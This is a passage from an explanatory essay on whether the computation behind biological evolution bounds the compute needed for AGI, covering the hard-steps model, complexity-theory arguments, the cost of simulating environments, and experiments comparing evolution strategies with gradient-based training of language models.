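A different kind of evidence comes from the date at which people appeared. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about half of the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years to evolve. This is odd, because the nuclear reactions that determine how long a star lasts seem to have nothing to do with mutation and selection. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out Carter's reasoning about how long intelligence would take to evolve on average, if nothing cut the process short:

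1. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
2. If the average were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, two unrelated processes would happen to take about the same time, which is implausible without special evidence.
3. If the average were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and those that did would be likely to produce it late in the time available.

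Carter concluded that the average is much longer. He explained this with what later writers call hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each is expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The steps must happen in order, and everything between them happens comparatively fast.

The chance that a planet completes n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. On the rare planets that complete all of them, the steps fall like n random points on a line, dividing the habitable period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. If the planet is habitable for a time T, then

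average time of step m = m × T/(n + 1),

and an average of T/(n + 1) remains after the last step. With four steps and a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the last step would come after about 4.6 billion years, with 1.1 billion years to spare. That is close to Earth's actual position, since climate models give it roughly another billion years before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable for complex life.

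The difficulty of the hard steps makes almost no difference to these dates. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy*, concludes that life's early start on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily. Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration, in which someone has to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and you hear about an attempt only if the person opens all five within an hour. In a typical success, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter or a third of an hour, and you can't tell which is which. If you replaced one of them with a lock that takes a million years on average, its time in the successful attempts would look the same.

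However, the dates can limit the number of hard steps. Hanson calculated that only 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did if there were seven hard steps, and fewer than one in a billion would if there were a hundred. This rules out the idea that luck sped up evolution through hundreds of separate improbable improvements.

The hard-step model also suggests that few hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were four, the last being human intelligence. The other three should be scattered over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them falls within the six or seven million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent. For the 600 million years since the first neurons, the chance is about 35 per cent. The evidence from octopuses and crows should lower that second figure, because it makes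 a hard step in the middle of this period less likely.

### How rare the dates make us

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable the steps were by asking how long each would take on average under Earth's conditions. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells like those of animals and plants (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence.

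They began with the deliberately vague assumption that every order of magnitude for the average waiting time was equally likely, from a few minutes (faster than bacteria divide) to 10^19 years. They updated these probabilities using the dates of the actual transitions. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of seeing those dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen while the Earth was habitable.

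After the correction, the dates of Earth's transitions still count strongly against very short average waiting times, because a transition that usually takes a million years is very unlikely to have taken a billion. They don't count as strongly against very long ones, because the corrected probability of Earth's dates levels off instead of falling to zero as the average waiting times grow towards infinity.

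The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has better than the stated chance of producing intelligence, before and after Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the dates into account.

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10^12 | Better than 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42%, then 2.6% | 66%, then 25% | 94%, then 68% |
| Also complex cells | 27%, then 0.2% | 51%, then 6% | 84%, then 30% |
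| Also sex | 18%, then 0.03% | 39%, then 1.4% | 71%, then 11% |

If all four transitions were necessary, intelligence probably evolves on fewer than one planet in 10^24, and there may be no other civilisation in the observable universe.

The figures for extreme rarity depend heavily on the starting assumption about how long a transition could take. The dates fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of 10^19 years, so allowing waits of up to 10^19 years largely determines how much probability goes to extremely long waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that, with three transitions, the longest permitted wait would have to be about 40 billion years to leave even a 10 per cent probability that Earth-like planets have better than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligent life. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, since a transition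 that required a precise combination of independent changes could take almost any length of time. They also accept that adopting SIA would overturn their result.

Most of this rarity has little bearing on AI. Life, complex cells and sex all appeared before the first neurons, and a programmer can simulate a population of animals without first evolving any of these. The transition to intelligence is the relevant one, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that it may have involved luck. Human language may depend on a specific combination of genetic changes that were useless individually, so selection could not have favoured them one at a time. If there were 40 such changes, each as likely to be absent as present, only one combination in a trillion would make language possible. But other researchers think that language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did, which would not have required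 such a coincidence.

### An Earth that was not ready

Carter dismissed short waiting times because he saw no reason for a long delay before people appeared. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of one. The early Earth could not have supported people, and it took billions of years to become a planet that could.

Oxygen is the clearest example. The atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, roughly halfway through Earth's history. Complex cells and animals both needed some oxygen, and people need much more. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people can't live for long with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of the oxygen in today's air. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, roughly 9 per cent of Earth's history. If intelligence could not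 have evolved before then, its late arrival isn't evidence that it was improbable.

Mills and colleagues also question the other main reason for believing in hard steps, that the proposed steps seem to have happened only once. Extinction may have destroyed the evidence of other attempts. For instance, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as unique. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. Alternatively, the first organisms to make a transition may have left no opportunity for others to make it.

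Mills and colleagues claim only to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which intelligence was impossible until there was enough oxygen and vertebrates had reached land. That version gave more weight to short waiting times, but still put over 60 per cent of the probability on chances below one in 10^12. As before, much of that probability comes from their initial assumption that waits could be long. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall examine another possible cause of delay, repeated catastrophes that set evolution back, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*.

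Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. He accepts that the planet took a long time to change after some steps, and adds to the model periods during which the next step could not happen. If these periods total D, the average time of the last step becomes

(n × T + D)/(n + 1).

The best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three if the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and the delays are 1.5 billion years. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, probably the origin of complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates people from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

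Telescopes may help to decide between Watson and Mills. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should have oxygen-rich atmospheres with traces of gases such as methane, which would soon disappear unless something kept replacing them. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find any such atmospheres. The search would test whether photosynthesis is a hard step, but even finding many of these planets would not show how often animals with simple nervous systems go on to become intelligent.

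### Turning luck into computation

The chance that a planet succeeds can be converted into an amount of computation. If a fraction p of planets produce intelligence, someone who simulates one planet after another will need 1/p of them on average to get a success. If each takes C operations, then

expected computation = C/p.

With Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP as C, the expected total is 10^47 FLOP if one planet in a million evolves intelligence, 10^65 if one in 10^24 does, and 10^1041 under Hard Intelligence. Increases this large would outweigh any saving that engineers could plausibly make by searching less wastefully than natural selection.

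However, Cotra starts from the first neurons, so p should include only the luck that came after them. If human intelligence was the only hard step in that period and takes a billion years on average, a rerun of 600 million years would succeed 45 per cent of the time, and the expected computation would only about double. If the average wait is a trillion years, the rerun would succeed about once in 1,700 attempts, which adds a little over three orders of magnitude to the expected computation. Watson's observation that 500 million years passed without a technological species fits both cases, since even an average wait of a billion years leaves a 61 per cent chance of that happening.

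The formula also assumes that a programmer abandons each planet after a fixed time and starts again. But a simulated planet, unlike Earth, need not become uninhabitable, so the programmer could keep it running. If there are several hard steps, continuing is far better than restarting, because a population that has completed one step does not have to repeat it. Suppose a planet needs three equally hard steps and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing them in the time available. Restarting after every failure would take a trillion runs on average, while continuing a single run would take on average about 16,500 times its original length. Continuing gives no such advantage if there was only one hard step after the first neurons, as the dates and the clever animals suggest.

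Ege Erdil, who estimated evolution's computation from the energy that reaches the Earth, allows up to six orders of magnitude for luck of this kind. That would raise his figure from 10^45 to as much as 10^51 FLOP. He also thinks the right adjustment might be zero. In the hard-steps model, the gaps between hard steps should be about as long as the time the Earth has left, hundreds of millions of years. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years. Erdil suggests that if the important part of general intelligence evolved during that change, it evolved too fast to have been a hard step.

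This inference is stronger than the model supports. A short period is unlikely to contain two hard steps, but it can easily contain one. The wait for human intelligence may have begun hundreds of millions of years before our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, with many animal lineages failing to take the step before one ape did. An adjustment of zero may still be right, but supporting it would require biological evidence, such as a demonstration that ordinary selection could turn an ape's brain into a human one without any rare coincidence.

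Under SSA, the extra difficulty that luck could hide has no firm upper limit. Six orders of magnitude corresponds to success on one planet in a million, which even a user of SIA could accept, and the dates don't rule out a much smaller fraction.

### Arguments from computational complexity

Some researchers reach a pessimistic conclusion from complexity theory, without considering other planets. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is intractable if the work grows so fast, typically exponentially, that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

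Biologists often picture evolution as a climb through a fitness landscape, in which each point is a genome and its height is how well the organism reproduces. They have usually assumed that a population soon reaches a local peak, even if there are higher peaks elsewhere. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev proved that this can be false. On some landscapes with only one peak and no valleys in the way, a population that always moves uphill takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of genes. If the number doubled with each gene, a hundred genes would require about 10^30 steps.

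If a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak on certain more rugged landscapes, whether or not it always moves uphill. The same limit would apply to engineers, who could not avoid it just by adding randomness or choosing mutations more cleverly.

But Kaznatcheev's results do not show that intelligence is out of reach. A population can keep improving indefinitely without reaching a peak, and human brains need not be at one. He argues that hard landscapes may explain why evolution never seems to run out of improvements. He proved that such landscapes exist but did not show that brains evolved on one, and he regards how common they are in nature as an open question for experiments.

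*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues, makes a more direct claim about AI, that nobody will produce human-like cognition by machine learning in practice, however much computing power grows. They imagine an engineer with ideal machine-learning methods and access to examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to find a program, no larger than a given size, whose behaviour resembles human behaviour at least slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this is intractable, because a method that could always do it efficiently could also efficiently solve another problem that computer scientists have strong grounds to believe is intractable.

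If this argument were right, it would make little difference whether evolution used 10^41 FLOP or a billion times more. The selection effect weakens the reply that evolution did produce human cognition, since we would see that success even if it had been a wild fluke. A better reply is that evolution faced a different task. It had no record of human behaviour to reproduce, and many other kinds of intelligent animal would also have counted as successes.

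The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples the engineer has to learn from. The proof covers patterns of behaviour in general, including ones that resemble nothing a person would do. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. Nobody knows an efficient way to factorise every large number, for instance, but anyone can find a factor of an even one. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need to define "human-like" precisely and show that such behaviour is hard to learn.

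Guerzhoy adds that a proof would have to consider the inductive biases of real learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern they learn most readily. Almost all children learn to talk and reason from a few years of experience, and a selection effect cannot explain such regular success. They succeed because they are born with brains already suited to this learning. A child's brain does very little computation in those years compared with evolution's total, so the computation needed to produce human-like intelligence depends mainly on how hard it is to find a suitable starting point.

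## How much of the world a simulation would have to contain

A worm turns because it has tasted something, and a crow bends a wire to reach food. In nature, the physical world supplies the taste, the wire and the food. A programmer who tests simulated animals has to compute whatever they sense and whatever happens when they act. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. People who otherwise accept her arithmetic disagree first about whether the total should also cover the environment.

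### What the neuron count leaves out

Sempere accepts Cotra's count of neurons, but he doubts that anyone could work out what those neurons did without also simulating what they responded to. A program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network, and simulated animals would also need a world. Sempere did not know how large the error from leaving this out was. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, suggested comparing the computation needed for the surroundings with that needed for the brains. An extra 10 per cent would disappear in the uncertainty of the estimate, an equal amount would be concerning, ten times as much would make the estimate a mistake, and ten billion times as much would be a disaster.

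Jennifer Lin made a broader objection in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022). According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she argues that a rerun of evolution needs at least three things besides neurons:

1. An environment as complex as the Earth was while animals evolved.
2. A space of possible architectures, or brain designs, that includes the ones evolution explored.
3. Bodies, or at least sense organs and limbs, that connect each brain to the environment so that selection can act on it.

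Lin thinks virtual reality is already good enough that simulating the world would not hold up progress. She thinks the simulation could still take a significant share of the total computation, but gives no figure.

Simple bodies take fairly little computation to simulate. Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated walking robots on a graphics processor that could do less than 10^14 FLOP per second, so each robot and the ground under it took less than 10^11 FLOP per simulated second. A body with muscles, skin and a gut would take more.

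Faster computers don't solve the problem of choosing which architectures to search. A search can find only designs that its programmer has made possible. The search space may contain no intelligent system if it is too narrow, and the search may never reach one if the space is too wide. Lin points out that brains differ from the neural networks of 2020 in ways that nobody knows how to specify fully. For example, signals in a brain run backwards as well as forwards, and its wiring changes during life.

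She suggests defining a space that includes the brains evolution produced and then calculating how much computation various methods would need to search it. Trying every design would give an upper limit, but one too high to be useful. Even a worm's 300 neurons have about 90,000 possible one-way connections between them, which allow about 10^27,000 possible wiring diagrams.

One reader of Lin's review thought Lin and Cotra disagreed because their intuitions differed. By this reader's account, Lin put the chance that the brain depends on some special architecture beyond current methods at about 50 per cent, and Cotra put it at about 10 per cent. The reader thought even 5 per cent was generous, given how far AI had already come.

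### One world for all the animals

The computation needed to simulate an environment is easier to estimate. Sempere's least demanding example is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks. One guide recommends a computer for it that can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply this by the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared and get 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is ten times as much as Grok 4's training took, but by Cotra's estimate, all nervous systems together would perform that much computation in about eight minutes.

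Sempere's other example is a planet with a realistic atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation this would take from a weather model that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that could do 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second. The computer needed 1,518 seconds, or about 25 minutes, to simulate a day of global weather, and did about 4 × 10^16 FLOP in that time. Each simulated second therefore took nearly 5 × 10^11 FLOP, so simulating the whole period of 10^16 seconds would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which happens to be almost the same as the total for the video game. Multiplying the computer's speed by 10^16 seconds gives a higher figure, about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt note that this is too high because the simulation can run faster than real time.

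The weather model was coarse, with points about ten kilometres apart. Halving that distance in all three dimensions typically requires eight times as many points and twice as many time steps, so the computation increases sixteenfold. At that rate, simulating the air would take as much computation as simulating all the neurons once the points were roughly five metres apart, about 2,000 times closer than in the original model. With points a millimetre apart, about the length of a nematode, the total would be around 5 × 10^55 FLOP. The computation required therefore depends heavily on whether the air has to be right only on the scale of a gust that a bird can feel, or also on the scale of a scent reaching a worm.

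### An Earth made of atoms

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, argues that a true upper bound requires simulating molecules. When a person learns, brain activity directly improves the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity and ignore the heart. But evolution improves DNA, and an animal's neurons affect its DNA's success only through their effect on reproduction. On this view, counting only the neurons is arbitrary, because the heart, the gut and the weather affect reproduction too.

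The post assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, it arrives at 10^70 FLOP, which appears to be an arithmetic mistake. The three factors multiply to 10^44 atoms, not the 10^40 in the post, and the total should be 10^60 FLOP, as Ahuja and Schmidt also concluded.

Even the corrected figure depends on two very rough inputs. The first, 10^44 atoms, would weigh only about a seventh as much as the atmosphere, so it leaves out most of the air and nearly all of the sea. The second, one operation per atom per second, is far too low. Programs that simulate molecules usually move every atom about 10^15 times per simulated second, which would raise the total to at least 10^75 FLOP, more than any conceivable computer could perform.

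The argument shows that neurons have no special status in natural selection, but not that a simulation needs to include the molecules. If a heart matters only because it helps an animal reproduce, a programmer may be able to replace it with a number for stamina, provided that animals with more stamina leave more offspring. Meandering Moose sees little reason to think that AI developers will ever run into the bound, and concludes only that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

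### A separate view for each creature

The Minecraft estimate assumed one copy of the game for the whole planet, but each copy serves only one player. The recommended computer can do 505 billion operations per second. Of these, 467 billion come from the graphics card, which draws what that player sees, and the other 38 billion come from the main processor, which does most of the computation for the landscape itself. Any number of inhabitants can share a landscape, but each senses it from a different place, so what each one senses has to be computed separately.

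Suppose, then, that every creature needs its own stream of experience as rich as Minecraft's. For the 10^21 nematodes in Cotra's estimate, the cost is

10^21 creatures × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

That is 50 million times the evolution anchor, which falls between a mistake and a disaster on Yagudin's scale. The ratio is so large because Cotra budgets only 10,000 FLOP per second for a nematode's nervous system.

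Cotra noted in her report that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and that larger networks could probably still get better at the same games. She therefore expected the AI to need more computation than its training environment. This is reasonable for an AI with a large brain, since a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second, does 2,000 times as much computation as the Minecraft computer. But most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from tiny brains, and running the same game would take vastly more computation than running one of them.

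One of Sempere's readers calculated how much computation a simulated world could use without adding much to the total. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, the world could take 4 × 10^24. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives each square ten metres wide almost 10^12 FLOP per second, more than enough to run a copy of Minecraft. A programmer could reduce the computation further by using a smaller planet, or by simulating places in detail only when animals are there.

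The reader admitted that this would not give every worm a rich world. Each of those squares has about 200 million nematodes, so each worm would get about 4,000 FLOP per second. But the reader thought that worms don't matter much and that only creatures about the size of a human need detailed surroundings. Divided among ten billion such creatures, the same computing power would give each one about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as much as a powerful graphics card and enough for nearly photorealistic images.

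The table puts all these estimates on one scale.

| What the simulation computes | FLOP per simulated second | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Compared with 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft, or a coarse global atmosphere | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 20 trillion times smaller |
| A Minecraft view for each of 10^10 large animals | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^37 | 2,000 times smaller |
| A powerful graphics card for each of 10^10 large animals | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^40 | 40 per cent |
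| A Minecraft view for each of 10^19 insects | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^46 | 500,000 times larger |
| A Minecraft view for each of 10^21 nematodes | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times larger |
| 10^44 atoms, at one operation per second each | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times larger |

The result depends on how many creatures need a detailed view of the world. Rendering twenty trillion Minecraft views would take as much computation as simulating all the neurons. That is enough for 2,000 views for each of the ten billion large animals, but only one view for every 500,000 insects.

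Worms don't seem to need a simulated landscape, since *C. elegans* has about 60 sensory neurons and can't see images. If each sensory neuron needed a new value ten times a second, 4,000 FLOP per second would allow six or seven operations per value. That is enough to look up how strong a smell is at the worm's position, but hardly enough to work out how the smell had spread through the soil.

But if a simulation gave the worm-like ancestors of large animals a very crude world, they might evolve nervous systems that were good enough for that world but a poor foundation for the larger brains that came much later. Shulman raised the possibility that our distant ancestors' brains were, by luck, unusually easy to extend. Nobody knows whether the details of those ancestors' surroundings had anything to do with that.

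Sempere also wasn't sure that a programmer could divide the world into squares so neatly. Animals and objects cross from one square to the next, so the computers simulating neighbouring squares have to exchange information constantly. If the program simulates only the occupied places in detail, it still has to store what the others were like, or a returning animal may find that its burrow has gone. A count of FLOP does not include this extra communication and memory.

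A simulated world that fits within the estimated computation now might exceed it later, as the estimate falls. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra assumes that better algorithms will halve the computation needed every two to three years, until the evolution anchor has fallen to a hundred-thousandth of its original size, or 10^36 FLOP. But Cotra was extrapolating from progress in machine learning, and better learning methods don't reduce the computation needed to simulate rain. If the number of simulated lives stayed the same and only the brains took less computation, simulating the world on the ten billion graphics cards would take 40,000 times as much computation as simulating the brains. An improvement that reduced the number of lives would reduce the computation for both.

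### Worlds built to favour intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that their estimate also leaves out bodies and surroundings. They consider a sceptic's objection that general intelligence can evolve only in a virtual world much like the one in which our ancestors lived. Simulating such a world would take far more computation than simulating a simple one, and would be "utterly infeasible" if it had to be accurate down to the smallest particles.

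They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. Our ancestors' world rewarded fast instinctive reactions and sharp eyesight as well as intelligence. An engineer could instead build a world in which animals succeed by abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. Many AI programs already work in abstract environments, such as mathematical symbols and simple games. A world without images also needs no graphics card, which accounts for over 90 per cent of Minecraft's cost.

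A simulated world can pose hard problems even if it takes little computation to run. A Go board has only 361 points, and updating it after a move takes almost no computation. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games of a match against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The challenge in its training came from an opponent that kept improving on the same board. Other animals may have challenged our ancestors in much the same way, and including them in a simulation takes no extra computation because the program is already running their brains.

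A sceptic can answer that AlphaGo Zero learned only to play Go. Nobody has shown that a world of symbols or board games is enough to produce general intelligence, and an engineer who designs a world to favour it has to know which challenges lead to it. Simulated animals in a simple world may master it and stop improving. Ahuja and Schmidt note that species that never became intelligent, such as microbes, may have greatly influenced the ones that did. A designer who leaves such species out may therefore omit something important without realising it.

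Designing the world also weakens the argument from evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence from the computation people would need to produce it by an evolution-like method. They spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress. A smaller world would also have a smaller population, so they would have had to guess both sizes. They gave up partly because the result would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed rather than on what it needed.

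The more a designed world differs from nature, the less we can infer from Earth's history about whether it will work. The same is true of a designed test of intelligence.

### Worlds that a neural network generates

An engineer can train a neural network to simulate a world instead of writing its rules by hand. The network, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what happens next, including the effects of an agent's actions. Another program can then practise inside those predictions.

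Danijar Hafner and two colleagues described a system of this kind, Dreamer 4, in September 2025. Its world model learned to simulate Minecraft from recorded videos. An agent then practised inside the model, without playing the real game during training, and learned to find diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The world model runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

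A processor of the type they used can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the imitation of Minecraft may need up to 2,000 times as much computation as the game. Giving each of ten billion large animals a learned world at that rate would take 10^41 FLOP, as much as Cotra's estimate for all the neurons. Learned worlds are more useful where nobody can write the rules, as with cloth, mud or a crowded street. But they depend on recordings, so an animal that tries something no recording contains may get an unrealistic result.

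Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it at 24 frames per second. DeepMind later reported that SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, could improve by practising in such worlds. But a rerun of evolution needs whole lifetimes and large populations, and DeepMind said at the announcement that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes and that interactions between several independent agents were still a research problem.

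Much simpler worlds can also teach skills that carry over to new tasks. Kinetix, which researchers at Oxford presented in 2025, is a two-dimensional world of circles, polygons, joints and motors. An agent trained on randomly generated tasks there could solve some human-designed tasks it had never seen. But all the tasks obeyed the same physics, so the result doesn't show that the agent could cope with a richer world.

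### Testing how coarse a world can be

Sempere suggested that researchers first estimate the coarsest world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, then calculate how much computation it would take to simulate. The calculation is fairly routine once someone has described the world, but the estimate requires experiments because calculation alone can't show which details matter.

Researchers could test how much detail matters by running the same search in several versions of a world, each more detailed than the last, with the same number of trials in each. They would then give the best creatures from every version the same unfamiliar problems. Suppose three versions required 10^8, 10^10 and 10^12 FLOP per creature per simulated second. If the creatures solved 20, 40 and 41 per cent of the problems, the middle version would contain nearly all the detail that mattered for those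 abilities. If they solved 20, 40 and 60 per cent, even the most detailed version might be too coarse.

The researchers should also repeat the comparison with the same total computation for each version. A world that needs a hundredth of the computation allows a hundred times as many trials, which could more than make up for its lack of detail. They would also have to remove each feature separately, since creatures might do well without realistic weather but badly without competitors.

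Results for simple abilities might not apply to harder ones. Extra detail might stop improving how creatures walk but still help them use tools or cooperate. The most convincing evidence would come from moving creatures into a more detailed world than the one they evolved in. If they could still solve new problems there without further selection, the details missing from their original world would not have been necessary for those abilities.

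## What experiments with artificial evolution show

Experiments can test two claims that matter to the argument about evolution's slowness. One is that selection trains a network far less efficiently than gradient descent. The other is that a simulated population will keep producing new abilities for as long as it evolves, and that evolving intelligence therefore only requires running the simulation faster.

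### How much one trial reveals

Researchers usually compare gradient descent with evolution strategies, which are evolutionary algorithms that perturb a network's numerical parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that scored best. For a network with d parameters, each generation works like this:

1. The program makes N copies of the network and adds a small random number to every parameter in each copy.
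2. It tests every copy and records one score for each.
3. It averages the N sets of random numbers, giving more weight to those that scored well, and moves the original parameters a small distance in that direction.

A score shows whether a copy's d changes helped overall, but not which of them helped. Gradient descent gets this information from backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. In a language model, running the network forwards takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), and working backwards takes about 4. A gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three trials, but it provides d numbers instead of three.

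The step that comes from N random perturbations points only partly in the direction of the gradient. If the score changes smoothly, the share of the step's squared length that lies in that direction is about

N/(N + d).

| Parameters (d) | Perturbed copies (N) | Share of the step in the gradient's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| 5 million | 1,440 | 1/3,500 |
| 5 million | 1,048,576 | 1/6 |
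| 7 billion | 30 | 1/230,000,000 |

In the simplest case, where the error curves equally in every direction, one exact gradient step of the best length could remove all of the error, while random perturbation would take about d trials to remove most of it, where d is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, random perturbation would need a million trials, compared with the equivalent of three for the gradient step, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

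The penalty can be much smaller in practice. If a network's score depends on only a hundred combinations of its parameters, random movement in the other directions does no harm, and d in the formula is effectively a hundred. Natural selection also avoided the largest penalty because it searched genomes, which hold far less information than the settings of a brain's synapses.

### Evolution strategies on large networks

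In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on simulated robots and Atari video games. Using 1,440 processor cores, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. The processors had to exchange only their scores, because each could regenerate the others' random numbers. On the Atari games, the method needed three to ten times as much play as the reinforcement learning algorithm they compared it with. Running more trials in parallel shortened the elapsed time, as people who consider evolution's duration irrelevant would expect.

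For years afterwards, researchers used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, cite a 2019 analysis in which the work needed to explore a network's parameters grew with the square of their number. They nevertheless tried using the method to fine-tune seven language models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, that is, to train already trained models further for a particular task. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9.

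Qiu and colleagues used only 30 perturbed copies per generation. One of their baselines was GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each question, compares their scores, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Every method could try the same number of training questions. The original models solved 8 per cent of the test problems on average. GRPO raised this to 29 per cent and evolution strategies to 44 per cent. In most cases, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the tries.

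By the formula, 30 perturbations of a 7-billion-parameter model should reveal almost nothing about the gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that few directions may matter after a model's main training, but they leave this question for later work. The baseline, GRPO, was also weaker than an exact gradient, because it has to try random answers to find out which score well, and a single score for a whole answer doesn't show which words were responsible. Both methods therefore learned from random trials, although GRPO varied the words of the answers instead of the model's parameters.

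Counting tries also leaves out how much computation each one takes. GRPO needs a backward pass and usually an extra forward pass through a reference copy of the model, so each of its answers takes four or five times as much computation as one from evolution strategies. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), evolution strategies generated about 15 times as many answers as GRPO and used 3.7 times as much computation, and a run three times as long used 11 times as much. But in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as much computation as evolution strategies, which generated 4.7 times as many answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched the computation by giving evolution strategies four times as many answers, and claims that evolution strategies produced a broader range of successful reasoning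 than GRPO. These ratios depend mostly on how many trials the experimenters chose to run, so they don't establish that either method generally uses less computation.

Studies also disagree about side effects. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly, evolution strategies could match GRPO's score while keeping the model's answers closer to the original model's. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite in its title, since catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new.

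*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that allows far larger populations. Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every entry in the matrices that hold most of a network's parameters. EGGROLL instead fills each matrix by multiplying a random column by a random row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy of the network instead of nearly 17 million, and a graphics processor can share most of the arithmetic between copies. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters.

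EGGROLL reached 35 per cent on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, which raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 per cent. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size on their hardware, so there is no GRPO result to compare with this one.

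In their most revealing experiment, they trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next character of a text. The model uses only integers and, judging from its dimensions, has roughly five million parameters. With 1,048,576 perturbed copies, its error was 3.40 bits per byte, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a similarly sized model trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data. But training with the copies took about 180 times as much processor time. With only two copies, the error was much higher.

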